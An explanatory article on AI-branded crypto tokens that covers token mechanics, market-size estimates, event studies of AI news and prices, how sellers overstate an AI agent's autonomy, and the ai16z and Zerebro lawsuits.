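# AI-branded crypto tokens: fraud and false claims about AI

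## What AI-branded tokens are and how they spread

AI-branded tokens are crypto tokens whose sellers promote them as connected to artificial intelligence. Some are used to pay for real computing work, some accompany a chatbot that posts on social media, and some only carry the name of a well-known AI product. The trade dates back to the token sales of 2017, grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and peaked around the turn of 2024 to 2025, when tokens attached to AI "agents" alone were worth between $15 billion and $20 billion. Most of that value was gone by mid-2025. Some sellers lied, others ran projects that simply failed, and much of the buying was open speculation without deception. Distinguishing these cases requires some knowledge of how a token works.

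### Tokens, wallets and pools

A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. (The word fragments that language models process are also called tokens, but are unrelated.) A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, which run the same programs and agree on the result, so no single operator can quietly change who owns what. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible payments and the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies. A buyer therefore cannot reverse a purchase and may never learn who took the money.

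People hold tokens through a wallet, which is software that stores a private key, a secret number that authorises payments. On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for tokens, a single key controls an ordinary account, and Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0* that the holder of the key has to sign each transaction. Anyone can look up which account paid which, but the record does not show whether a person or a program used the key, so it cannot by itself confirm a seller's claim that an AI runs the wallet.

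To create a token, a person publishes a short program that keeps a list of balances and chooses a name, a ticker symbol and a total supply. No registry checks the name against existing trademarks or the sales pitch against the facts, so a token called "Claude" or "GPT" may have no connection to the AI model or its developer. Launchpads are websites that let anyone create and sell a token in minutes without programming. Many set the early price by a formula called a bonding curve.

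New tokens often trade against a liquidity pool, which holds reserves of two assets and uses a program to swap one for the other. The usual design keeps the product of the two reserves constant. If a pool holds 100 million tokens and $100,000, the price is the ratio of dollars to tokens, a tenth of a cent. If a billion tokens exist in all, the market capitalisation (latest price times number of tokens) is $1 million. Suppose someone who holds 200 million tokens, worth $200,000 on paper, sells them all. The pool's token reserve rises to 300 million, so its dollar reserve must fall to $33,333. The seller receives $66,667 before fees, a third of the paper value, and the price drops by 89%. Starting from the original pool, a purchase of about $41,400 would double the price and add $1 million to the market capitalisation.

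Market capitalisation is therefore not money that holders could take out. In an extreme case from June 2026, CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap*, a running list on a site that tracks token prices, showed a token called Cortex with a market capitalisation of $9.8 million and $12.88 of trading in a day.

### Four kinds of offer

The oldest kind is the AI network token, which is used to pay for, reward or govern computing, data or models that many parties supply. On Render, for example, owners of graphics chips rent out spare capacity and earn RENDER tokens, which customers spend on 3D rendering or AI jobs. Sellers claim that demand for the service will create demand for the token. Buyers get a token they can spend on the network, often with a vote on its rules, but no share in a company's profits. Many of these networks have working software, but it is much less clear whether they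 are cheaper than an ordinary cloud provider. Allen and colleagues complain that the industry has concentrated on showing that decentralised training of large models is feasible and has yet to provide a direct cost comparison.

An agent token belongs to one AI agent, usually a chatbot with a social media account and sometimes a wallet. A typical large one is AIXBT, whose agent posts market commentary and trading ideas. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that the token had 421,080 holders in November 2025 and puts the funds under the agent's management at $3,393. Two of the paper's three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. The pitch for agent tokens is that the agent will act, earn money or attract a following, and that the token's price will rise as a result. What holders get varies a lot. The Block's *What are AI agent tokens?* (2026) mentions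 access to the agent's services, a share of its revenue and votes on its development, but adds that many agent tokens are essentially meme coins. Their price depends on attention, and they give holders no claim on earnings or assets.

Other coins borrow a known AI name. CoinGecko's June 2026 list included Moltbook, named after a social network for AI agents, and KellyClaude and clawd, whose names play on Anthropic's model Claude. The seller of such a coin may leave buyers to infer a link with the product without explicitly claiming one. A shared name can mean that the product's makers approve of the coin, that a hobbyist's agent runs on the model, or nothing at all. Buyers receive the coin, but the name alone gives them no further rights.

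The fourth kind is an investment scheme that promises returns from an AI trader or an AI "miner" (mining means earning new coins by helping to maintain a blockchain). The buyer hands over money or crypto and gets a balance on a website, and perhaps a token. Mirror Trading International, a South African company, took in bitcoin for what it advertised as an automated trading program. In 2023 a US federal court, in a default judgment, ordered its founder to pay about $1.7 billion in restitution. Legitimate software can look similar. Giza, one of the projects in the sample of Yu and colleagues, offers automated allocation of crypto savings and had about $6.9 million under management in November 2025. Its users keep their money in their own wallets instead of handing it over, but the researchers could not trace Giza's trades from outside either.

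The borders leak. A network token can sit in a price site's "agents" category, and an agent token can also borrow a famous name.

### When a bad purchase is a fraud

Fraud here means that a seller knowingly makes a false statement about something material, which is anything a reasonable buyer would care about. The buyer must also rely on the statement and lose money as a result. Some laws loosen some of these requirements, but this working definition excludes many things that people call scams.

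A collapse in a token's price shows a loss but doesn't prove fraud. *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025), a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues with figures updated to September 2026, covers 364 projects that have both a token and public code. In 107 of them, the developers had updated the code within the past 180 days although the token was worth less than $1 million in total. Because their developers were still working, these projects are probably failures rather than frauds. Another 50 had a token worth more than $1 million but code that nobody had updated for half a year. That looks worse, but it doesn't prove deceit, since these projects may also have private code.

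Hype is harder to classify as fraud because a slogan like "the future of intelligence" is too vague to be false. "The agent makes its own trades" is a statement of fact, and if the seller knows that an employee makes the trades, the first elements of fraud are present. Yu and colleagues looked at four projects with public wallet addresses and could not establish for any of them whether the software acted alone or a human approved its actions. Outsiders can therefore suspect this sort of fraud much more easily than they can show it, since the seller holds the evidence needed to settle the question.

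Some of the trade is plain gambling. For Blockworks' *Crypto AI agents are mostly old tech in new packaging*, a reporter chatted with the agents behind various coins. One of them, Gluteus Maximus, played a flatulent Roman emperor, and it is hard to see what false statement a buyer of that coin could have relied on. Another recommended the token of a crypto exchange that had long been bankrupt, but terrible advice from a chatbot is not by itself a lie by whoever sold the coin.

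In a pump and dump, the organisers raise a price through misleading promotion or coordinated buying, then sell to the people they have attracted. In a rug pull, the creators drain the liquidity pool, or sell their own holdings into it, and abandon the token. The seller of 200 million tokens in the example above could be the person who made them. AI washing means overstating to buyers or investors what AI a product contains or what it can do, and a company with honest accounts and a rising share price can still be guilty of it.

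A pump and dump and a craze look alike on a price chart. Yu and colleagues see in agent tokens the same pattern that earlier research found in organised pumps, where early entrants profit at the expense of later ones. But they attribute the rise to excitement about AI, not to explicit coordination in messaging groups.

### From the token sales of 2017 to the coins of 2026

The first AI coins appeared during the boom in initial coin offerings (ICOs), public sales of new tokens to fund a project. Michigan Public (2026) describes a frenzy of investment in the months before the crypto market peaked in January 2018, then a crash. SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, issued its token during that boom. In 2024 it joined two other AI projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, whose token trades as FET.

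OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, just after the exchange FTX collapsed and in a year when Bitcoin fell from about $50,000 to under $20,000. Despite the downturn, AI tokens rose sharply within two weeks of the release, and coins with "ChatGPT" in their names followed.

The agent craze began with Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey built in March 2024. One of its posts later inspired somebody to create a meme coin, GOAT, and The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) traces thousands of AI-themed tokens back to that episode. In October 2024 the launchpad Virtuals Protocol began to issue agent tokens, and in November ai16z, a project with an AI-run investment fund as its theme, took off. Money was going into agents specifically rather than AI crypto in general. According to CoinGecko's *2024 Annual Crypto Industry Report*, Virtuals' own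 token gained 7,649% in the last quarter of 2024, while the tokens of three big AI infrastructure projects gained between 6% and 10% and FET lost 17%. CoinGecko's agent category grew from $4.8 billion to $15.4 billion that quarter. The Defiant's *Spot Trading Volumes Surged to Record $6.46 Trillion in Q4* gives the rise as 322%, but the two totals make it about 221%.

The total market value of AI agent tokens peaked on 6 January 2025 and fell 43.5% in about a week, according to Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout*. The newsletter still told readers to "expect agents to continue dominating 2025." The Block quoted Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto investor Dragonfly at the time as saying that these agents were chatbots with meme coins attached, and barely agents at all apart from their posting. Yu and colleagues report that agent tokens fell 88–99% through mid-2025, alongside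 a wider decline in AI-themed tokens and meme coins.

People still launch coins around new AI products in 2026, but the sums are smaller. Moltbook opened in January, and by June the coin with its name had a market capitalisation of $1.8 million. Two other coins, KellyClaude and clawd, were at $1.6 million and $2.8 million.

### How large the sector is

Estimates of the total value of AI tokens vary widely by source. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reported a peak of $69.9 billion in December 2024, using figures from the firm CryptoPresales. For December 2025, the same article gave two totals: $16.8 billion from the price site CoinMarketCap and $25.4 billion from CoinGecko. Category names can also mislead. ForkLog's *AI-agent token market cap drops nearly 17%* shows FET as the largest token in CoinGecko's "AI Agents" category in January 2025, but FET is a network token. It was still the largest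 in June 2026. The most recent broad figure, from CoinMarketCap's *AI Tokens Lead for a Second Day as Crypto Stalls*, also includes "big data" tokens.

| Date | Market capitalisation | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $69.9 billion | All AI tokens | CryptoPresales, in ForkLog |
| 6 January 2025 | about $20 billion | Agent tokens | cookie.fun, in Blockworks |
| Mid-January 2025 | about $11.4 billion | CoinGecko's AI Agents category | ForkLog |
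| June 2026 | $2.78 billion | The same category, 615 coins | CoinGecko |
| 1 September 2026 | $16.03 billion | 979 tokens from CoinGecko's AI categories | Shen and colleagues |
| Late September 2026 | about $25 billion | "AI and big data" tokens | CoinMarketCap |

The count by Shen and colleagues is the most careful of these. They started from 1,837 listings, then removed 545 with no market capitalisation, duplicates, and 216 whose only AI category was "AI meme coins", which they did not consider projects with products. Their count therefore underrepresents AI meme coins, the tokens that cause most of the trouble. Infrastructure makes up about three quarters of the value of the projects they could classify, and ten tokens account for 57.8% of the overall total.

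They also followed the 275 tokens that had a market capitalisation in April 2025. Seventeen months later, 195 still traded, but the group had lost 36.4% of its value, nearly all of it because prices fell rather than because tokens disappeared. New tokens kept appearing, and most were tiny. The median token in the September 2026 count had a market capitalisation of $234,397, compared with $5.2 million for the earlier group, and 39% were under $100,000.

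## Why the word AI raises a token's price

Most AI-branded tokens end up worth little, but the label can add a lot to a token's price for a few weeks or months. To measure the effect of AI news on a price, researchers have to estimate how the price would have moved without it. A token that gains 30% after such news might have gained 25% anyway because all of crypto was rising.

### How to measure a reaction

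The standard tool is the event study. The researcher uses ordinary days before the news to estimate how the token usually moves with the wider market. This gives a forecast for each later day, α + β × (market return), where α is the token's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this forecast, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over a window.

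Suppose an invented token has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, so it tends to move one and a half times as far as the market:

| Day | Market | Forecast | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | +3% | +10% | +7% |
| 2 | −4% | −6% | −1% | +5% |
| 3 | +1% | +1.5% | −2.5% | −4% |
| Sum | −1% | −1.5% | +6.5% | +8% |

On day 2 the price fell, but by much less than forecast, so the abnormal return is positive. The result also depends on the window used, so a researcher who stopped after day 2 would report 12% instead of 8%.

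A synthetic control replaces the forecast with a blend of coins that the news should not have affected. The researcher chooses a blend that closely tracked the AI token before the event. Suppose this blend is 70% coin A and 30% coin B. If A then rises 10% and B falls 10%, the blend rises 4%, so an AI token that rose 24% gained 20 percentage points more than the blend. With either method, the researcher will also attribute to the event the effects of anything else that happened only to AI tokens during the window.

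### The months after ChatGPT

Ante and Demir (2024), in *The ChatGPT effect on AI-themed cryptocurrencies*, ran an event study around 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. They started with the 15 tokens in CoinGecko's AI category and dropped five that traded less than $20,000 a day. They forecast each remaining token's returns from Bitcoin's, using data from 100 earlier days. On average, the ten tokens beat the forecast by 2.71% on launch day, 18.26% over one week and 41.68% over two weeks, and nine of the ten beat it over the two weeks. These are logarithmic returns, so 41.68% means that a typical token ended about 52% above its forecast price.

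More than half of the gain came on one day, nine days after the launch, when Google searches for ChatGPT were reaching their first peak. Ten tokens is a small sample, and the two-week figure has a standard error of 13.5 percentage points.

The forecast also used an oddly low β of about 0.04, meaning that the tokens had hardly moved with Bitcoin in the preceding months. Ante and Demir call this surprising. A mismatch of dates between the two price series would also produce a low β, and the paper reports no check for one. The estimate is hard to reconcile with *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023), which found that AI tokens and other coins moved closely together until the launch. The low β makes little difference to the two-week total, however, because Bitcoin moved by only about 1% in that period.

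Saggu and Ante used a method related to synthetic control that also weights some days more than others. Their price data covered October 2022 to the end of January 2023. They compared 16 AI tokens from CoinGecko with 15 of the largest other coins, and a looser group of 86 "AI and big data" tokens from CoinMarketCap with 85 large coins. In the narrow group, the launch raised prices by an estimated 10.7–15.6% in one month and 35.5–41.3% in two. In the broad group, the statistically significant estimates were lower, at 5.7–6.9% and 9.8–13.2%.

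Large coins are a questionable match for small tokens, so the authors also used two indices that exclude the biggest cryptocurrencies. The two-month gain for the narrow group was slightly higher with these indices. The effect looks less secure in a simpler version of the analysis, without the special weights, because it disappears once they control for market capitalisation. But market capitalisation rises with the price, so this control removes much of the rise they wanted to measure. Trading volume is a fairer control. With volume alone, the simpler estimate is 17.7% over two months and is no longer statistically significant.

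So there probably was a ChatGPT effect, though its size is uncertain. The authors overstate the case in Crypto Valley Journal when they write that the effects were "truly attributable to the ChatGPT launch". The two-month figure includes the effects of excitement that could be attributed either to the launch or to later AI news. In late January 2023, for example, BuzzFeed's shares jumped 120% after the media company announced that it would use OpenAI's technology.

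Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, a review of whether these tokens offer anything beyond ordinary centralised AI services, cites a peak gain of over 41% within two weeks for both studies, but only Ante and Demir measured gains over two weeks. The 41.3% in Saggu and Ante is the top of a range for two months. Neither study followed prices past January 2023, so they don't show how long the gains lasted.

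### DeepSeek and other later news

AI news can also lower a token's price. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model on 20 January 2025, and markets reacted a week later. Fortune (2025) reported that the tokens NEAR and FET had each fallen 10% in 24 hours. CryptoPotato's *AI Token Prices Fall Following DeepSeek R1 Release* attributed the wider sell-off to fear that the model's low cost could undermine the valuations of established AI firms.

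According to The Defiant's *DeepSeek AI Debut Sparks Crypto Market Sell-Off Amid Rising Tech Competition*, the whole crypto market fell 8% over a similar 24 hours. Subtracting that fall, as in the event study, leaves a drop of about two percentage points specific to the AI tokens, or none if they usually swing a little more than the market. This comparison covers only two tokens on one day, but it suggests that "AI tokens crash on DeepSeek" would have been a poor description of what happened.

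Share buyers were more discriminating. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% between 24 and 27 January, while Meta gained 1.9% and Amazon barely moved. This makes sense if cheaper AI means less demand for chips and lower costs for companies that use them. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, warns that these dates also fell in earnings season and doesn't attribute the price changes to the release. But the general link between AI news and AI shares has better support. In an event study of 29 model releases by five leading developers, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure around the release dates.

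At least one piece of news was directly relevant to the tokens' sales pitch. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 model switched off. The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* describes traders bidding up the tokens of networks whose builders argue that no company or state can shut them down. That argument is open to doubt, but it is a reason to expect more customers for those networks.

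### What a new name did for shares

The effect of a label is easier to isolate in stock markets, because a company can change its name without changing its business. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that switched to internet-related "dotcom" names. They found that the companies' shares earned cumulative abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, with no decline afterward. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet.

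They called the increase permanent, which in hindsight means that it outlasted the announcement during a boom. After internet shares crashed in mid-2000, companies began to drop the ".com". In *Name Changes*, a summary of his own research, Rau reports that these deletions also brought abnormal returns, of 64% over sixty days. Mutual funds that adopted the name of a fashionable investment style took in about 30% more new money than expected over the following year, although their performance did not improve.

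A new name does not always raise a company's share price. *What's in a Name?*, a study of 107 Australian companies that changed their names between 1995 and 1999, found some evidence of negative abnormal returns, especially after major changes. The study covered name changes of all kinds, so it is only weak evidence against the dotcom result, but it suggests that a fashionable word matters more than having a new name.

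The effect was much shorter in the blockchain craze of 2017. *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, by Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019), examines each US public company's first mention of blockchain in an 8-K, the form for reporting significant events to investors. Their journal article, *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, separates companies with an existing blockchain product from "speculative" ones, such as those with a vague future plan. Speculative filings multiplied in the last quarter of 2017, as Bitcoin soared, and investors reacted positively to them over the first seven days. Most of the resulting share-price gain was gone within 30 days, according to a passage quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Many Talked, Few Walked*.

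Price gains lasted only slightly better when companies announced actual investments in blockchain. CXO Advisory summarises a study of 207 US-listed stocks in which an immediate abnormal gain of 15% was followed by a 10% reversal. Some individual stocks swung more sharply. Wolf Street's *“Blockchain” Stocks Collapse by 40% to 90%* (2018) reports that UBI Blockchain's shares rose about 1,500% to reach $115 on 18 December 2017, then fell to $8.25 by 25 January.

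### Prospects, attention or a later buyer

Prices may rise partly because buyers learn something real about a token's prospects. ChatGPT convinced millions of people that AI was useful, so a network that rents out chips or sells AI services could reasonably expect more business. But the tokens that rose had no direct connection to ChatGPT, and a free chatbot from OpenAI might just as well have taken customers away from them. The dotcom result is stronger evidence against this explanation, since companies with little internet business gained as much as those with a lot. Agent token valuations are also evidence against it, as Yu and colleagues found market capitalisations more than 10,000 times the money that the agents managed, compared with ratios below one for established crypto finance services.

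Over longer periods, buyers do seem to tell projects apart. Shen and colleagues tracked 59 AI-agent projects that were prominent in April 2025 and still had a priced token in September 2026. The median project had kept 21.8% of its market capitalisation, but two, Venice.ai and Theoriq, had grown more than twelvefold. All 59 shared the AI label, so the label can't explain why their outcomes differed so much.

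Limited attention fits the first few weeks better. Nobody can follow thousands of coins, so people buy the ones the news brings to mind, and a reader of AI news can easily find AI tokens in a price site's AI category. The timing of the December 2022 jump supports this explanation, since nothing about the tokens themselves need have changed nine days after ChatGPT's launch. Saggu and Ante also found that increases in Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" were associated with higher returns on the narrow group of AI tokens, but only after the launch. Large coins showed no such link. Prices were much less closely linked to news on a terminal used by professional investors, which suggests that amateurs did most of the buying.

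Still, the search terms accounted for only 2% to 9% of the daily variation in returns. These markets are also small. A token needed only $20,000 of daily trading to enter Ante and Demir's sample, so a modest number of distracted traders could move its price a lot.

Other buyers know that a label changes nothing but expect to sell to someone who thinks it does. Traders did this openly during the blockchain craze. Fortune's *Companies' Stocks Are Skyrocketing When They Pivot to Blockchain* (2018) describes experienced day traders who bought renamed companies to profit from the price surge that followed such announcements, with high-frequency traders and algorithms joining in. The evidence for AI tokens is less direct. Ballis and Anastasiou (2023), in *Testing for Herding in Artificial Intelligence–Themed Cryptocurrencies Following the Launch of ChatGPT*, found that investors imitated one another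 when prices were falling. Holders who were ready to sell quickly might behave this way, but so might investors who were simply panicking.

The crash in agent tokens doesn't settle why people bought them either, since it would be expected both if buyers only wanted to resell and if the public simply lost interest. Separating these motives would require asking buyers why they bought, or at least tracing how long each wallet held its tokens. Most likely, attention starts the rise and resale makes it bigger, since a plan to sell to a later buyer only works if headlines keep attracting new buyers.

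### Tokens as stand-ins for AI shares

A more respectable-sounding reason to buy a token is that it can stand in for shares in an AI company. In mid-2026 the public could not buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI on a stock exchange, so there was demand for substitutes. Crypto exchanges offered futures linked to the two companies. These are contracts on a price and do not make the holder a shareholder. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the Anthropic contract fell 1.8% and the OpenAI contract 5.0%, while shares in the rival Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell 35.1%. It is plausible that a competitor's release would lower these prices, but Taboga cautions that thin trading, the markets' design and the kind of people who use them may limit how informative the futures prices are.

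A token without even a contractual link to an AI company is a much looser substitute for AI shares. In June 2026 an investment firm pitched Worldcoin, the token of a project that scans people's eyes to certify that they are human, as a proxy for AI shares. Days later a co-founder of the project sold tokens. Founders sell for many reasons, and the timing is not evidence of wrongdoing or of an arrangement with the firm. It is more useful for a buyer to ask why the token's price should follow AI shares.

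An exchange-traded fund's price stays close to the value of the shares it holds because large dealers can swap fund units for those shares, and profit from doing so when the two prices differ. Worldcoin holders can't swap their tokens for AI shares, so the token will follow AI shares only for as long as other traders treat it as an AI investment. AI tokens in general have a poor record of following the AI industry. Taboga notes that in the eighteen months after DeepSeek R1, use of both open and closed AI models grew and demand for AI chips did not decline. Over much the same period, the AI tokens that Shen and colleagues followed lost more than a third of their combined value.

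## Claims that an AI agent acts on its own

Besides putting "AI" in the name, sellers of agent tokens usually make an autonomy claim, a statement that an AI system decides and acts without a person choosing or approving each step. Buyers are backing a new sort of investor or performer if the claim is true, but may be backing an ordinary person with a chatbot if it is false.

Some of the confusion comes from the two meanings of "autonomous." Allen and colleagues point out that in AI research, an autonomous agent acts on what it perceives and learns instead of strictly following fixed rules. Blockchain developers use the word for programs that are hard to tamper with or shut down, however simple. Modern AI agents are often autonomous in the first sense, but whoever runs their servers can still turn them off.

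A crypto wallet lets an AI agent pay and trade without a person approving each transaction. It doesn't make the agent smarter or harder to shut down. Allen and colleagues call this automation, and they add that AI agents can get similar access to conventional financial systems. Sellers often treat "it has its own wallet" as equivalent to "it runs itself", which is a much stronger claim.

### Five questions for the seller

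"The agent runs itself" is too broad to test, but it can be broken down into questions with factual answers.

A language model responds to text, including standing instructions, news, prices and messages. In Eliza, the software framework behind the ai16z project, developers define an agent through a character file with a biography, a backstory, sample conversations and directions. Someone has to set up every agent, so a character file is not a sign of fakery. How far an agent acts on its own depends on whether people keep adding instructions after the launch, and how specific those instructions are. An operator who writes "you are excited about this token today" has already decided what attitude the agent will express.

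An operator can control what an AI agent's account says without writing any of it, by generating ten drafts and publishing the one he likes. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, which describes an experiment with a sealed-off chatbot, cites Truth Terminal as an account that needed a person to copy and post its output by hand. Followers had no way to check whether the operator copied it faithfully.

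A developer who gives an agent the private key to a wallet can keep a copy, and either of them can then sign payments.

**Who can switch the system off, or change it?** People whose money an agent manages may well want somebody to be able to stop it when it malfunctions, so "nobody" is not necessarily the best answer. A seller's admission that there is an off switch is a problem only if the sales pitch denied it.

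The most informative question is what happens when nobody intervenes. If the developers left the agent alone for a month, it might keep posting and trading, stop at the first error, or wait indefinitely for an approval. An agent is still mostly autonomous if it needs an occasional restart, but not if it needs a person for every trade.

The answers can differ from one activity to another. An agent may post freely all day and never touch the money.

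### How a chatbot passes for an investor

Suppose an AI agent has a social media account and a public wallet. At 14:00 it posts that it likes a token called PEAR, and at 14:02 the wallet buys $5,000 of PEAR. The software may have chosen the token and signed the purchase. Or it may have chosen the token, and an employee read the post and placed the order. Or an employee may have decided to buy PEAR at noon, told the software to sound enthusiastic about it, and then placed the order.

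All three versions leave the same public record. The story looks verified because the purchase is real, but Allen and colleagues write that blockchains make transactions transparent, "not reasoning".

When people can talk to a convincing chatbot and watch it say odd things that no marketing department would approve, they may naturally assume that the same software handles the money. Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* found that people ran a fund that enthusiasts had credited to an AI agent. The comments it collected in October 2024 included "First AI agent running a fund by itself".

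More sober sources can also credit agents with acting on their own without enough evidence. *AI agents*, a page on the Ethereum project's website, says the agents Luna and AIXBT control their own wallets. It also says Luna chose and paid the winners of a mural contest, which it calls the first case of an AI hiring humans for crypto. That may be correct, but readers can confirm only the payments from Luna's public wallet, and an employee could have picked the winners. Blockworks Research describes agents in general more modestly, saying they manage their wallets "with the oversight of an individual or a DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members usually hold tokens and vote on how to use shared money.

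### ai16z: the AI venture fund

ai16z was the most prominent attempt to sell an AI investor. Shaw Walters, a developer who usually goes by his first name, launched it on 24 October 2024 on Daos.fun, a site where people raise crypto for a fund, issue tokens in return and trade with the money for a fixed period. The project's name played on a16z, the short name of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its AI character, "Marc AIndreessen" or AI Marc, played on the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen.

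Protos quoted the fund's page as promising a venture fund "fully managed" by this character. The launch announcement from ai16z (2024), signed in the character's name as "Founding AI", made a slightly weaker claim. It promised "a high degree of autonomy" in the early stages, with a fully on-chain AI protected by sealed hardware as the ultimate goal.

Even as designed, AI Marc would have relied heavily on people, weighing and carrying out their ideas. Members of the DAO would recommend tokens and state how confident they were. The software would calculate what each tip would have earned and give more weight to members with good records. Members would lose a lot of trust for a confident tip that failed, but only a little for a tentative one. Members who held more tokens would also have more influence.

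The project published notes on two public audio sessions from its first few days, when the system was still unfinished. These notes are the best evidence of what AI Marc could do at the time. According to ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), the chatbot could already post and reply on its own, apart from occasional repairs. The developers were still building its ability to trade and did some live coding during the session. The project's stated goal was for AI Marc to act on the blockchain himself, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf", and it promised autonomous trades "in the near future".

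ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024) is more explicit. The agents ran on test servers and on developers' own machines, and keys generated in sealed hardware were a plan for later. When somebody asked when AI Marc would start trading, the answer was a sequence of three phases: tests of the infrastructure, then practice trades without real money, then live trading.

Before phase three began, Andreessen posted about the bot, and the token's market capitalisation briefly reached $96.6 million, nearly a hundred times the fund's assets of around $1 million. Both figures come from The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), published on the same day as the second audio session. The article described the bot as "in charge of a fund", but its last paragraph quoted the project's statement that autonomous trading was still to come.

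Protos published its correction within days, on 30 October according to the later lawsuit. It reported that people were trading the money in every supposedly AI-run fund on Daos.fun, and called this AI washing. It added that Daos.fun itself never claimed that AI agents owned or controlled the funds. The article puts ai16z's assets at about $96 million at the peak, but it seems to confuse them with the fund's market capitalisation. The project's own notes still support the article's main point.

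On 1 November, the weekly update from ai16z (2024) still introduced the project as a fund "led by an AI-powered version of Marc Andreessen", but it also listed AI autonomy in trading as a goal.

By December the claim had become more plausible. Walters told the podcast Bankless that AI Marc was now conducting trades. In the edited transcript, *Dialogue with ai16z founder Shaw* (Yuliya, 2024), he describes the agent as in closed testing and managing about $8 million in some 800 tokens. He doesn't say whether anyone approved its trades or who else held the keys. The pitch of an AI-managed fund was therefore premature at best when the first buyers acted on it, though it may have been partly true seven weeks later.

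#### The lawsuit and the end of the token

The token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025, with a market capitalisation above $2.6 billion. By March it had lost 92%. In between, Andreessen Horowitz demanded a name change, and the project became ElizaOS. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarises the lawsuit that gives these figures. Gorka Pikabea filed it in a New York federal court on 20 April 2026, on behalf of everyone who had bought the token since its launch. The defendants were Walters, his company Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson and the DAO. According to the complaint, at least 3,945 wallets had losses.

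Its central allegation was that the defendants advertised a venture fund under an independent AI agent while Walters and other insiders controlled it. It cited the Protos article. Two further allegations had nothing to do with autonomy:

- In November 2024 Walters said publicly that the project would not create a new coin, although he had allegedly been working on one for at least two weeks. When he released it, an older coin with almost the same name fell about 87%. The complaint also alleges that a wallet linked to a partner in the project sold just before an announcement by Walters.
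- In late 2025 the project replaced the old token with a new one and increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Existing holders allegedly received only 60% of the new tokens, and the rest went to private investors, the team and entities under the defendants' control. On these figures, someone who had owned 1% of the old supply would have ended up with 0.6% of the new one.

No court decided whether any of this was true. In August 2026 Walters announced that the team had settled by handing over its remaining treasury and available funds to a group of holders. In a post quoted in The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), he called their claim "ridiculous" but said the team lacked the money to fight it. He declared the token completely dead, said the foundation behind it was winding down and promised that Eliza would never again be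 associated with a token. The settlement is weak evidence of who was right, since defendants who can't afford to fight a claim may settle whether their case is good or bad.

The October 2024 notes would have been awkward evidence for both sides. They show that the people behind ai16z knew AI Marc was not yet trading, but also that the project disclosed this to anyone who listened to the sessions or read the notes, which makes it harder to argue that the project hid it. A court would have had to decide whether a correction in the project's notes made up for the claim "fully managed" on the page where people bought the token.

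The Eliza framework is real software, which makes an AI-run fund feasible but is not evidence that AI ran this one. By December 2024, 3,300 people had starred the framework on the code-sharing site GitHub, 880 had made their own copies, and developers were proposing about eight changes a day. Walters said it was not technically outstanding and attributed its popularity partly to a feature that let agents post on X without the official access that cost $5,000 a month. He plans to continue with the framework now that the token is gone.

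### Zerebro: four products and a complaint

Zerebro's token appeared on 25 October 2024, a day after ai16z. Its founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, promoted an AI agent of the same name, a toolkit for developers, a website for launching agents, and paid access to their own AI models. In February 2026 a Canadian buyer, Jonathan Beckwith, sued them in the same New York court. His *Complaint for Damages* (2026) alleges that none of these products ever worked and that the founders secretly managed the token's market.

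| Product | What the founders told buyers | What the complaint alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Zerebro, the agent | It plans, remembers and acts on many platforms with minimal human involvement | It had no independent control of wallets or accounts, and people configured, scripted and supervised whatever it did |
| ZerePy, the toolkit | Outside developers can use this open-source code to build their own agents | The public code was little more than placeholders, with no installer or developer documentation |
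| Zentients, the launch website | Anyone will be able to create an agent and its token without programming; release is "weeks away" | It never got beyond a promotional concept |
| Paid model access | Customers will pay in ZEREBRO to use the team's "jailbroken" models | The founders never opened the service and had no billing system or access keys for it |

The allegation about ZerePy looks wrong, or at least much too sweeping. The complaint itself reproduces Yu's launch post of 21 December 2024, which links to the code, and a chart showing that changes to the code clustered around the turn of the year. The GitHub page of Blorm, the organisation that published the toolkit, shows 577 stars and 252 copies. Blorm's *ZerePy*, a copy that its owner froze on 14 January 2025, has 214 saved changes.

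The introduction to ZerePy lists a command-line tool and connections to X, Discord and several blockchains. Another copy includes instructions for getting started from a template. Huber, a programmer who worked on the toolkit with the Blorm team, says he designed its initial structure and the part that lets an agent carry out a series of actions from a plain-text request. He also says the toolkit served as a base in several hackathons. Huber isn't a neutral witness, and GitHub stars don't show that software works well, but ZerePy is still much more than placeholders.

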